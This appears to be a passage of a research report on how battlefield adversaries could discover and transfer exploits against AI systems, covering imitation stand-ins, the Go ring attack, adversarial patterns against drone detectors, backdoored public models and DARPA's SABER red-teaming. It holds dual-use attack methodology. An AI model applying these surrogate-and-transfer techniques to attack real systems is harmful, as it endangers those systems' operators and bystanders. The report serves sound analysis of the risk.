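Imitation learning trains one policy to act like another. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, the adversary records the situations the target faced and what it did in each, then trains a network to predict the action from the situation. This doesn't require access to the target's internals.

The network is reliable only in situations like the recorded ones. Suppose it predicts the wrong action 1% of the time in familiar situations. A wrong action can take the simulated episode somewhere the real target never goes, where the network has nothing to go on. In the worst case, every action after the first mistake is also wrong, and the expected number of wrong actions in an episode of T steps is

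Σ_{t=1}^{T} (1 − 0.99^t)

That comes to about 0.5 wrong actions in 10 steps, 2 in 20 steps and 37 in 100 steps. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, there would be only one in 100 steps.

An attack makes the problem worse because the adversary tries to lead the target into situations it doesn't normally reach. This affected both Zhao and colleagues' predictor for Atari agents and Johanson and Bowling's models of poker programs.

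One remedy is to keep collecting games and updating the stand-in while the attack develops. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, did this in four simulated contests between two robots, including the one between a runner and a blocker that Gleave and colleagues used. Their training repeats three steps:

1. The adversary plays the target and records the games.
2. One network learns to tell the target's behaviour from the imitator's, and the imitator learns to fool it.
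3. The imitator predicts the target's next action, and the adversary learns to use this prediction when it chooses its own.

In an enhanced version, Bui and colleagues also train the imitator to keep the adversary's score down, because there are few recordings to copy early in training.

The table shows how often each adversary won against the same targets. The 2021 method builds on Gleave and colleagues' approach, and neither uses an imitator.

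| Contest | Ordinary opponent | Gleave and colleagues' method | 2021 method | With imitator | With enhanced imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 48% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass (runner and blocker) | 38% | 56% | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 22% | 36% | 73% | 72% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The imitator doubled the win rate in Sumo Humans but didn't help in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Ants, the target can usually force a draw by jumping to the ground, so most of the trained adversaries ended up with draws. Gleave and colleagues' blocker won 86% of the time in their own test but 56% when Bui and colleagues ran it, so the rankings may depend on how they ran each method.

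In another test, they hid the target's position from the trained adversaries. In Sumo Humans, the adversary with the basic imitator still won 69% of the time, while the 2021 method's win rate fell to 1%. The imitator's predictions seem to have given the adversary most of the information it needed about the target's movements, although the imitator itself could presumably still observe the target.

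The imitator helps the adversary make better use of its episodes against the target but doesn't replace them, and the adversary still needs more than a force in the field could get. Each round of training begins with new episodes against the target. Bui and colleagues report 35 million time steps, plus another 10 million that probably went into retraining the target to resist the attack. If an episode lasted 500 steps, 35 million steps would be 70,000 episodes.

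They also proved a bound that helps explain why the contact has to continue. Let π be the adversary's policy while the imitator was training and π* the policy the adversary ends up with. The imitator's score on its training objective is then within

2K · max_s √D(π, π*)

of the best possible score against π*. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the two policies act in situation s. K includes the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight given to each step's reward relative to the step before. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, that factor is 10,000. The bound therefore promises little until the adversary has almost stopped changing its behaviour, and a search for exploits involves changing it a great deal.

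Wang and colleagues suggest a similar approach for Go, in which the adversary could train a separate network to predict the target's replies instead of running the target's own. This network would start as a copy of the target's, so the adversary would need the target's weights. Starting from a random network would avoid this, but Wang and colleagues expect that to take more than the tens of millions of time steps Bui and colleagues used to imitate simpler agents.

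A Go program makes roughly 100 moves in a game, so ten million moves would take about 100,000 games. Recordings of ordinary play might supply some of these. For example, KataGo played about 57 million games against itself during training. But even a complete record of those games would probably contain few positions like those in the attack, where the adversary most needs accurate predictions.

### When imitation is cheap

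Imitation works much better when the target follows a simple rule. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which agents take turns giving to each other. The recipient gains more than the giver loses, then rates the giver. Other agents see these ratings and may give less to an agent with a poor reputation.

The learner doesn't know the rules that the others follow. It sees what they do and trains a network to imitate each of them by minimising

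E[(π̂_j − a_j)²]

where a_j is what agent j gave and π̂_j is what the stand-in predicts it would give. Similar networks predict the ratings. The learner plays a batch of real episodes, updates the stand-ins and then freezes them. It improves its own policy in simulated episodes with the frozen stand-ins before going back to play more real ones.

In the main test, the learner earned 99% of what it would have earned if everyone had cooperated fully. Giving it the other agents' actual policies instead of stand-ins did not measurably improve its result. Four standard methods that learned without stand-ins ended up acting the same way whatever the situation.

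The learner did better because it could calculate how a small change in its own behaviour would affect everyone else's. An adversary with the target's weights can make a similar calculation. A stand-in made of neural networks also allows this, but the results describe the stand-in, which may differ from the target.

The learner looked for the best response to fixed policies, as an exploiting adversary does, although it wasn't trying to make anyone fail. In a version based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned to take advantage of partners in good standing. The other agents' rules depended on a few numbers, such as two reputation scores. A small network can learn such a rule from limited data, but a drone that reacts to camera images has a much more complicated policy.

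An adversary that can query the target's model can choose the inputs, record the outputs and train a copy on them, which is called model extraction. It can fill gaps in the recordings by querying the model on situations where the copy's predictions are uncertain, instead of waiting for those situations to arise. An adversary facing a fielded agent can't submit inputs, so it would have to create each of those situations in an engagement.

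### Training a stand-in with no contact

The adversary may not need to observe the target at all if it knows what the target is for. In the RAND experiment, Zhang and colleagues included three cases between full knowledge of an image classifier and almost none. In every case except full knowledge, they trained a stand-in, used the fast gradient sign method to find harmful changes to the images, and then tried the changed images on the target.

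| What the adversary had | Target's accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| The weights, architecture and training data | 8% |
| The training data and architecture | 10% |
| The training data, but a wrong guess at the architecture | 16% |
| The architecture, but its own data | 15% |
| Its own data and a wrong guess at the architecture | 18% |

The target's accuracy was 73% before the attack, and random guessing among its ten categories would give 10%. With the least information, the adversary still caused 85% of the drop in accuracy that it could cause with full knowledge.

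The table also shows roughly how much each piece of information helped the adversary. Knowing the architecture lowered the target's accuracy by a further 3 to 6 points, and having the training data lowered it by 2 to 5. Once the adversary had both, the actual weights added only 2 points. Zhang and colleagues give one figure for each case, so a difference of a point or two could be chance.

They tested the case where the adversary knows least by blurring the images used to train the stand-in, as if the adversary had a different camera. The target's accuracy under attack was then 20% instead of 18%, so the attack was almost as effective.

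An owner might try to protect a model by splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each, and replacing the deployed one if its weights leak. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three parts. Each model was weaker because it had seen less data, and an adversary with no inside knowledge cut its accuracy to between 10% and 12%, only slightly better than the 8% for a stolen model trained on all the data.

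Shuffling the pixels of images before they reached the classifier worked better. It made the attack much less effective, however much the adversary knew about the model, because the adversary's stand-in processed images differently. But it also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20%.

The experiment was limited to digital attacks on a small classifier. The stand-in's training images also probably resembled the target's closely, even in the least informed case, since blurring was meant to make the two sets less alike. An adversary who didn't know which objects a military classifier had learned to recognize, or what kind of sensor it used, would probably do worse.

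An agent also picks up habits as it learns to act, and a stand-in for an image classifier doesn't reproduce them. Huang and colleagues could practise on similar Atari agents because they had the target's simulator. An adversary without that simulator would have to build one and guess which outcomes the target had learned to pursue.

### Practising on a public relative

An adversary can skip much of this work if a similar system is freely available. Wang and colleagues tested this by playing the attack they had trained on KataGo, unchanged, against two other Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. They expected both programs to be superhuman at the settings used. An earlier version of ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

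| Target | Games won by the attack | Success rate | Games for an even chance of a win | Games for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 8 of 132 | 6.1% | 12 | 48 |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 | 3.5% | 20 | 84 |

The figures in the last two columns come from the formula for repeated tries. They are uncertain because the attack won so few games. The results against Leela Zero are consistent with a true success rate between about 2.7% and 11.6%, so the adversary could need from 6 to 26 games for an even chance of winning at least once. Against ELF OpenGo, it could need from 9 to 60.

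The adversary had practised only on KataGo, so it found the exploit without playing any games against these two programs. Even a low success rate is notable, since the best human players almost never beat them.

Wrong predictions probably held the adversary back. During these games, it still planned ahead by predicting KataGo's moves, but its actual opponent often played differently.

The human expert on the team did much better. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot set up by someone unconnected with the research. It was then the strongest bot available on a popular Go server. At 95% confidence, his true success rate was at least 68%, so a player with his skill could expect to win on the first attempt. He also won after giving the bot three, five and nine extra stones at the start. A professional given nine extra stones would be virtually certain to beat anyone.

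This result isn't directly comparable with those in the table, because the bot was a version of KataGo. But he also beat Leela Zero when it examined 100,000 positions before each move. Other players have since used the same method against ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

The expert had learned a general plan. He got the program to surround a group of his stones, surrounded the ring it had formed, and captured the ring before the program responded to the threat. Because he understood why the plan worked, he could adapt when an opponent replied differently. The trained adversary couldn't adapt this way because its predictions were tied to KataGo. An adversary may therefore gain a lot by working out why an exploit works on the stand-in before trying it on the target.

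### Small differences between stand-in and target

Even two versions of one program can have different weaknesses. KataGo's developers have published versions from throughout its training, and Wang and colleagues tried their attacks on several. An attack developed against the latest version also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier and weaker one. An attack developed against that early version didn't work well against the two later ones. A weaker target is therefore not necessarily more vulnerable to an exploit that beats a stronger one.

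Too much practice on one version can also make an exploit less likely to transfer. An earlier attack by the same team tricked KataGo into ending the game while it was behind on points. For much of its training, the adversary beat both the latest version and the older, quarter-trained one more than 90% of the time. It went on practising against the latest version alone, and its win rate against the older one eventually fell to about 22%. An adversary that can't test on the target wouldn't notice such a drop, because its results on the stand-in would still be good.

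To block that trick, Wang and colleagues added a rule to KataGo that stopped it from passing too early. The rule accidentally gave the modified program, which served as the stand-in, a fault that the original lacked. In a position called a seki, whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should pass. The modified program often couldn't pass, and one adversary learned to set up such positions. It consistently beat the modified program but lost to the original, which could pass.

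The ring attack, which is the one the expert learned from game records, also came from practice on the modified program, but it beat the original in all 1,000 games played with KataGo's search turned off. It transferred because KataGo's misjudgement of rings was unrelated to the added rule. An exploit carries over only if it relies on a feature that both systems share, and a stand-in can resemble the target in nearly every other way but lack that feature.

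The stand-in and the target may also differ in how much they search. KataGo can play directly from its network's output or examine many positions before moving. The adversary that used the passing trick had practised only against KataGo without search, and it won every game against that version. When KataGo examined just eight positions a move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. It rose to 88% when the adversary's predictions accounted for the search, but dropped to 8% when KataGo examined 16 positions a move.

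The ring attack held up much better, probably because the adversary had practised against increasingly deep search, up to about 131,000 positions a move. It still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions a move. An adversary that doesn't know how capable the target is can prepare by practising on stand-ins stronger than it expects the target to be.

A stand-in can be useful, however, even if it searches less than the target. Wang and colleagues reviewed games that the ring attack had lost to KataGo at a million positions a move, and found five in which the attack had thrown away a winning position. They had the adversary choose again with better predictions of KataGo's replies. It found a correct move in two of the five cases when it assumed that KataGo examined ten positions, in three when it assumed 100, and in all five when it assumed 100,000.

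A stand-in can also go out of date. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary won none of its 50 games against a version released the following May, even when that version examined only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the updated networks, using about half as much computing as the original training. After that it won 47% of 400 games, with KataGo examining 4,096 positions a move. They could do this only because the updates were public. An adversary with only an old copy would have practised an attack that beat the copy but failed against the current version.

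### From digital practice to physical objects

A Go position is the same input for the stand-in and the target, but cameras and other sensors make their inputs differ even when the adversary has the target's exact model. Zhang and colleagues studied this difference by designing printed patterns to hide a Jeep from a drone. The attacker had complete knowledge of the three object detectors it targeted, so the stand-ins were perfect copies.

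When the researchers added the patterns to the images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three models. They then printed the patterns, fixed them to the Jeep and filmed it with a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. At about 100 feet, the patterns could still cause detection errors, such as marking the Jeep as two separate objects. Above that height, the patterns stopped working because the camera could no longer capture them clearly.

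The comparison is imperfect because two of the detectors weren't designed for desert scenes, and one often labelled the Jeep as a building even without any patterns. But the tests still show a large loss that wasn't caused by a lack of information about the target's model.

In the physical test, the adversary also couldn't choose the camera's distance or angle. Surveillance aircraft may operate much farther away than the drone did, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the patterns might have to be at least as large as a football field, which would rule them out for a moving vehicle.

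An exploit that works in nearly every test on single images can still fail against a system that processes video. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a pattern fooled the detector in 99% of frames, at 30 frames a second, the detector would still identify the vehicle correctly about once every 3.3 seconds. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the correct identifications would probably come in clusters, with longer gaps between them. But a few may be enough for the detector's owner to follow the vehicle.

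An exploit based on movement may be less sensitive to image quality than a printed pattern. If a drone reacts badly when an object approaches in a certain way, it only has to detect the object, and the object's fine details matter less. The adversary would still need a simulator that reproduced the drone's flight, sensors and delays well enough to produce the same reaction.

### What the stand-in needs to share

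Evidence from Go suggests that a shared training method can be enough for some transfer. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all learned mainly by playing against themselves and choosing moves with a similar kind of search, but KataGo had its own network and training games. Programs that learn this way seem to get little practice with the rings of stones used in the attack, because they rarely produce them in ordinary play. Two drones whose policies came from similar simulators could likewise share a weakness in situations the simulators left out.

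In the RAND experiment, similar data and similar architecture each helped the attack, but neither was essential when the two models had learned the same task. In the attacks on language-model agents, models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses, perhaps because their training had more in common.

Shared components could make transfer even more likely. If a manufacturer builds a drone's vision system on a freely available model, an adversary can practise on that model without seeing the drone. But other parts of the system can stop an exploit from working. KataGo's search defeated the passing trick, and scrambled images defeated most of the attack on RAND's classifier. Zhang and colleagues recommend running several detectors at different image scales because a pattern is unlikely to fool all of them. An adversary who practises on a stand-in for only one part of a system may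 therefore greatly overestimate how well an exploit works.

An adversary that doesn't know which features matter can practise on several different stand-ins and keep only the exploits that work on all of them. In the example with 1,000 tactics, about 15% of those that worked on one stand-in were real. If the adversary tested the tactics on two stand-ins with the same error rates and unrelated errors, about 77% of those that worked on both would be real. The share would be lower if the errors were related, as they would tend to be if both stand-ins came from the same inaccurate simulator.

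The adversary can also use its first engagements to check the stand-in. If an exploit works 90% of the time on the stand-in and equally well on the target, the chance of two failures in a row is only 1%. After two failures, the adversary therefore has good reason to doubt either the stand-in or the way it carried out the exploit. For an exploit that was supposed to work 6% of the time, it would need 49 straight failures to have similar doubts at the usual 95% level. Practising until an exploit is highly reliable on the stand-in therefore also lets the adversary find out in very few engagements if the exploit doesn't transfer.

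## How much interaction does a battlefield adversary get?

An adversary that has practised on a stand-in still has to try its exploits on the real system. How often it can do so depends mostly on how many of these systems its opponent uses. A force might meet a rare missile a dozen times in a war, but a mass-produced drone dozens of times a day. If the force captures a working missile or drone, its engineers can run the software in a workshop as often as they like, so the number of encounters matters much less.

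### What limits the adversary

An encounter is useful only if the adversary can see how the target behaved and the target then stays the same long enough for the lesson to apply. A rough estimate of the adversary's budget is

useful encounters = r · f · d

where r is the number of encounters a day, f is the share in which the adversary gets a clear view of the target's behaviour, and d is the number of days before the owner changes the target.

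Suppose an army faces 100 attacks a day by one type of drone and sees one in ten clearly. If the drone's owner updates it every 30 days, the army gets 300 useful encounters with each version. If the army instead faces one missile a week, sees half of them clearly, and has six months between updates, it gets 13. Units also have to share what they see, because 300 encounters spread over 30 brigades are only ten each.

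In a simulator, the adversary can replay the same moment and change one thing. In the field, two tries of the same tactic differ in light, weather and angle of approach, and any of these may explain why one worked and the other didn't.

An outside observer can see an autonomous system fail and miss the cause. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road at night. A bystander would have seen only that the car didn't brake. Zhang and colleagues recount from the official investigation that the software reclassified her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time, it discarded its record of her movement, which left it too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

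Combat footage can also leave it unclear whether a tactic caused a failure. The Lancet-3 is a Russian drone that carries explosives and crashes into its target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a video from January 2024 in which one locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Lancets were reportedly having trouble with their automatic lock-on at the time, so a fault could easily have caused the miss. But if the defenders had just tried a new tactic, they might have credited the tactic instead.

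Suppose 20% of such attacks miss anyway, a tactic that works makes 80% miss, and the defenders think there is a 10% chance that theirs works. They should raise that estimate to 31% after one miss, 64% after two in a row, and 88% after three.

Failed attempts can be expensive. Suppose one of 50 candidate tactics always works, the others never do, and the adversary loses a vehicle in half of its failed attempts. On average, it will lose about 12 vehicles before it finds the right tactic. Testing on wrecks or dummies would cost far less, as long as the target attacks them the same way it attacks real vehicles.

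The target may also change between discovery and use. If updates arrive at random, 60 days apart on average, and the adversary takes 30 days to confirm an exploit and teach it to its troops, there is a 39% chance that the target will have changed by then. The change may not affect the weakness, but the adversary won't know until it tries again.

### What recovered drones reveal

Ukraine publishes some of what it learns from Russian wrecks, and can do so within a month. In June 2025, its forces shot down a Shahed-136 attack drone from a new series called MS. By 27 June, military intelligence specialists had taken it apart and published their findings, as Khrystoforov reported in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (2025). The drone contained an infrared camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer designed for AI and video processing.

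The same computer has turned up in other weapons. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* reports that the V2U, a Russian drone that seeks out and crashes into targets, uses a Chinese minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin. In August 2026, Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* reported a Jetson Orin in a missile. The evidence is weaker for the Molniya, a cheaper Russian drone. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes an account of one that carried only a camera and a computer, but treats the type of computer as speculation.

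Anyone can buy such a computer, so an adversary can reproduce part of the drone's hardware without capturing one. But the computer runs whatever software its owner installs, so the model number reveals little about what the drone has learned to recognise. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* used images of downed and dismantled Lancets to identify numerous Western components. Such lists are mainly useful for tracing suppliers and tightening sanctions.

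The most useful part of a crashed drone for finding exploits is the trained model in its storage. The crash may destroy the model, or encryption may make it unreadable. An intelligence agency that extracted one would have good reason to keep quiet about it, so public reports are a poor guide to how often this happens.

The adversary may not need to extract the model if the drone's computer still works and accepts images. At 30 images a second, the computer could process a million in about nine hours, giving the adversary grey-box access to the part that recognises objects without another encounter. To study how the drone flies, engineers would also need a simulator that changes the images as the drone moves.

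It can be hard to tell how a drone works even when examiners have the hardware. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian technical analysis that found no components in the V2U that would let an operator control it. The report says the drone is likely fully autonomous and that Russia keeps refining how the drone is used. But Militarnyi describes a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile network, and a modem can receive commands. The examiners may have looked at different batches, or the modem may have had another purpose.

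An adversary that misjudged whether software or a remote pilot was steering the drone would look for the wrong kind of weakness.

### Public models and other sources of access

If a manufacturer starts from a public model, the adversary can practise on that model, but it won't exactly match the deployed version. Smith and Ingram (2025), of the US weapons laboratory Sandia, explain in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that developers usually compress models to run on small computers such as the Jetson. To do this, developers store each number in the model less precisely and remove parts that contribute little. Compression may slightly reduce accuracy, and it may also change which inputs the model fails on.

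Public models also give an adversary a chance to plant a weakness. A "backdoored" model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. An adversary that got such a model into a drone's supply chain would already know the exploit and need no encounters to discover it. Smith and Ingram report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024. Those models contained ordinary malware, so the finding shows that harmful files can get onto such sites, but not that anyone has planted a backdoor in a weapon.

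Weapons sold abroad can end up in joint exercises with the seller's rivals. In December 2015, Reuters reported that Greece had switched on a Russian-made S-300 air-defence system during joint drills with Israel. Military and diplomatic sources said this let Israeli pilots test how the system's radar tracked them. As far as anyone has reported, the S-300 did not use a learned policy. An exported drone that did could give an adversary the same opportunity, though the export version may differ from the one its maker keeps.

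Espionage can reveal the design without any contact. In 2016, Chinese businessman Su Bin pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to steal data on military aircraft, including the F-22 and F-35. A trained model is much easier to copy than an aircraft, because anyone with the file and the software to run it has a working copy.

Heavy use gives an adversary many encounters even if it never captures anything. Ukraine's air force counted 810 Russian drones and decoys in a single night in September 2025. Most long-range drones like these fly to fixed coordinates, and it isn't clear how many of the 810 had machine vision. If 2% did, Ukraine would have had about 16 encounters with machine vision that night, more than the missile in the earlier example provided in six months.

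Some encounters would be more informative than others. Defenders learn little from a drone that explodes far from any camera, and if they shoot one down early, they don't see how it would have attacked. Effective defences therefore reduce the defenders' chances to learn, though they also produce more wreckage to examine.

### How quickly armies have adapted

The clearest wartime figures are for Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell with no learned policy. In written testimony to the US Congress in March 2024, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said that Excalibur hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. That drop raises the number of shells needed for at least a 95% chance of a hit from three to 49.

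Jammers were already known to drown out satellite signals, so Russia did not have to discover the weakness. It presumably spent the six weeks adjusting equipment and moving it to the right places. The case is therefore better evidence of how fast an army can apply a known method than of how long it takes to find a new one.

Israel's defences let through a growing share of Iranian missiles during the twelve-day war of June 2025. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a US think tank, estimated that 8% got through in the first half of the war and 16% in the second. Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles and changed its missile types, launch sites and timing as the war went on. But Israel may also have been saving interceptors, so the increase can't all be attributed to Iran learning from its earlier salvos.

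Drones that guide themselves at the end of the flight are a closer match, because their software usually includes a trained neural network. This "terminal guidance" is meant to let the drone finish its attack after jamming has cut off the operator. Public evidence on how well defenders have countered the software is mainly videos and anecdotes, without success rates.

| Case | Change | Period | Is there a learned component? |
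|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur shells | Hits fell from 70% to 6% | Six weeks | No |
| Iranian missiles | Share getting through rose from 8% to 16% | Twelve days | None known |
| Lancet-3 lock-on | Reported malfunctions, rate unknown | Late 2023 to early 2024 | Probably, for recognising targets |
| V2U | Continuing changes, rate unknown | 2025 onwards | Probably, for recognising targets and perhaps for choosing them |

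The systems in the last two cases had a learned component but may not have had a learned policy. A drone can use a neural network to find a vehicle in an image and hand-written rules to fly towards it. KataGo, in contrast, learned how to act, and its weakness was in what it had learned. None of the wartime cases clearly shows an adversary finding a weakness in a learned policy.

These adaptations also affected each other. Militarnyi says that the V2U carries only one GPS module, probably because Ukrainian jamming made satellite navigation unreliable. The drone presumably navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. Jamming therefore seems to have led Russia to use machine vision, which gives Ukraine a different kind of system to study.

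Both sides also use drones that a person steers through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The Institute for the Study of War reports that both sides had difficulty using drones with machine learning at the front in 2024 and early 2025, and turned to making more fibre-optic drones. Each fibre-optic drone that replaces an autonomous one gives the enemy one fewer encounter with the autonomous software.

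### The dispute over the risk

Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that attacks designed to hide objects from AI are less of a threat to US defence than academic research suggests. They argue that an adversary needs to know a lot about the target, that many attacks are impractical outside a laboratory, and that cheaper methods often work better.

Their radar test shows that an attack might work only briefly. They trained a model to find and identify vehicles in radar images, then added simulated reflectors to the vehicles. Reflectors are cheap metal objects that show up as bright spots. The model's combined score for finding and identifying vehicles fell from 57% to 32%, but was 56% after they retrained it on images with reflectors. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect even before the retraining.

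They also compared crude changes to voice recordings with an attack designed using AI techniques. Both targeted a system that identifies the speaker, tested on clips in Mandarin Chinese.

| Change to the recording | Speaker identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Noise calculated by an AI attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Adding static and lowering the sampling rate both worked better than the AI attack, while lowering the volume worked slightly worse. None of these three crude methods required any knowledge of the system. But the comparison is unfair because the AI attack was built to fool transcription software and hadn't been optimised to hide who was speaking.

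Zhang and colleagues note that newer attacks need less knowledge. One, FAKEBOB, uses only queries. It succeeded 70% to 100% of the time when played through the air, and 34% to 68% of the time against systems it had not been developed on. The tests took place in quiet rooms with the microphone next to the loudspeaker. When Zhang and colleagues sent ordinary and altered recordings over a real radio link, static made both too noisy for the AI to transcribe.

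Tests on their own image classifier support the other side. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data still did most of the damage possible with full knowledge, so transferring attacks from another model can make up for much of the missing knowledge. They answer that an adversary would still have to deliver the attack. It could change the pixels directly only by breaking into the military's network, where it could do worse damage by other means. A physical object would need a pattern that still works at a distance and from different angles, and theirs stopped working above about 100 feet.

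The argument about knowledge weakens further if the enemy captures a drone, since its computer may contain the exact model. The owner can update the software in response, but first has to notice that the enemy has found a weakness. Drones packed in crates at the front may also be harder to update than a server.

A fix may not last either. Retraining the model defeated the reflectors, but Zhang and colleagues didn't look for a better arrangement against the retrained model. In Go, Wang and colleagues retrained their adversary and it beat the updated program, but they had a copy of that program, which an enemy would have to obtain.

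The two sides are closest on simple exploits, since both can agree that an enemy with little knowledge might do well with something simple. Zhang and colleagues define an adversarial attack as an AI-based technique for fooling a classifier, so a traffic cone on a robotaxi would be a cheap "nonadversarial" method of the kind they expect an enemy to prefer, whereas this report counts it as an exploit.

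The study is also narrower than its conclusion may sound, because it covered only hiding things from systems that recognise images, radar returns and voices. It left decoys for later work and did not test an agent that decides how to move. A decoy may be easier to make than a disguise, since it only has to attract the system's attention once.

Later work has taken both sides. Smith and Ingram agree that many academic attacks may fail in real conditions. They add that an attacker can often do more by breaking into the computers around a model than by calculating inputs to fool it. Imani and Lan argue in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* (2026) that an enemy with its own AI could watch a team of drones, probe its responses and adapt its deceptions as the team tries to correct for them. Each drone might act sensibly on what it sees while the team as a whole fails. Their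 position paper has no measurements, so it doesn't show how many encounters such an enemy would need.

The evidence from Zhang and colleagues is convincing for printed patterns seen from high altitude, but it applies much less to a drone that attacks every day and reacts consistently to something the defenders can easily do.

### What military studies assume

Studies of military agents usually give the attacker far more access than an enemy could expect. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and Purdue University trained a command agent on a modified version of StarCraft II, with symbols for tanks, infantry and aircraft. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues, 2023) describes two battles, one in which the agent's force has to cross a dry riverbed and defeat the defenders, and another in which it has to defend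 a base.

The attacker intercepts reports from the battlefield and alters them before they reach the agent. It has access to the agent's weights, so it can calculate the most harmful small changes directly. These changes made the agent perform much worse. Unexpectedly, partly trained agents resisted them better than fully trained ones.

To do this in a war, an enemy would have to obtain the model and compromise either the sensors or the network. An enemy with that access would need no trial encounters, so the study doesn't show how many an enemy without it would need.

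MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, built a method for owners to test agents before they deploy them. Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, demonstrate it on a strategy game of their own called CyberStrike. The method has three steps:

1. It records the agent playing normally.
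2. It goes back to a moment in a recorded game and changes one item of what the agent observes, keeping the change within the range that a faulty sensor might produce.
3. If the agent then acts differently enough, the method simulates the rest of the game to see how much difference the new action makes.

The computing needed grows with N · L, where N is the number of changes that alter the agent's action and L is the average number of steps left in the game. With 3,000 such changes and 40 remaining steps, the adversary would simulate 120,000 steps, which a computer could do quickly if the game is simple. Trying combinations of changes takes far more computing, because 10,000 possible changes form about 50 million pairs.

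An owner can do all this because it has the model and the simulator. An enemy in the field can't go back to the moment before a drone turned and change one sensor reading. The method could find a weakness that no enemy would come across. Bissey and colleagues' limits on what counts as realistic only partly reduce that risk.

### What SABER is testing

The US military research agency DARPA set up the SABER programme to find out how well such attacks work on real vehicles. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told potential contractors in March 2025 that nobody had demonstrated such an attack in an operational setting (*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025)). According to DARPA's *SABER* page, earlier tests took place under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, and the security risks of these systems "remain largely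 unknown".

The programme brings together a "red team" of attackers who can combine physical objects, attacks on AI, hacking and electronic warfare. Bastian hypothesises that a team with these tools can assess a system better than one without them. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he says that earlier work focused too much on the model and too little on the sensors, data links and surroundings.

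The first target is a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. The second is a small drone, and the team tries to make it fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The work on each target lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says that each experiment will last at least seven days. Four experiments would give the red team at least 28 days with each target. If it could watch 20 runs a day, it would see 560 runs in 28 days. That is enough to distinguish a tactic that works 20% of the time from one that works 10%, but not to compare many tactics that differ by so little.

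DARPA also plans to vary what the red team knows. It lists white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, the last of which apparently means almost no access. The team will get general information about each target beforehand and may get a stand-in to practise on. It can learn from one assessment to the next, but won't have a continuous back-and-forth with the vehicle's operators. If DARPA reported the results for each level separately, they would show how much access matters.

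The programme's main score is less suited to that question. Bastian defines the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

P is the target's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. The aim is for R to rise 40% above its starting value by the fourth experiment.

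Suppose the weights are equal, T and C are both 1, and the attack at first slows the vehicle to 80% of its normal speed. R is then about 1.07. If the team cuts T and C to 0.6, R rises to 1.5, which meets the 40% goal even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. The number of runs the team needed affects the score only by adding to the time and cost.

Bastian's slides use the drone's mission failure rate in place of performance under attack in the formula. A more damaging attack would lower the score if the formula were taken literally. He presumably means the drone's success rate under attack.

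DARPA planned to start the programme in November 2025. SIGNAL Media describes four months of preparation before the first exercise, so on that schedule the ground-vehicle tests would run until about the end of 2026. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported BAE Systems' $3.9 million contract to work on the programme.

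No results appear to be public yet. Participants in the exercises need security clearance, and DARPA must approve anything they publish, so the figures on how access affects the attacks may stay secret.
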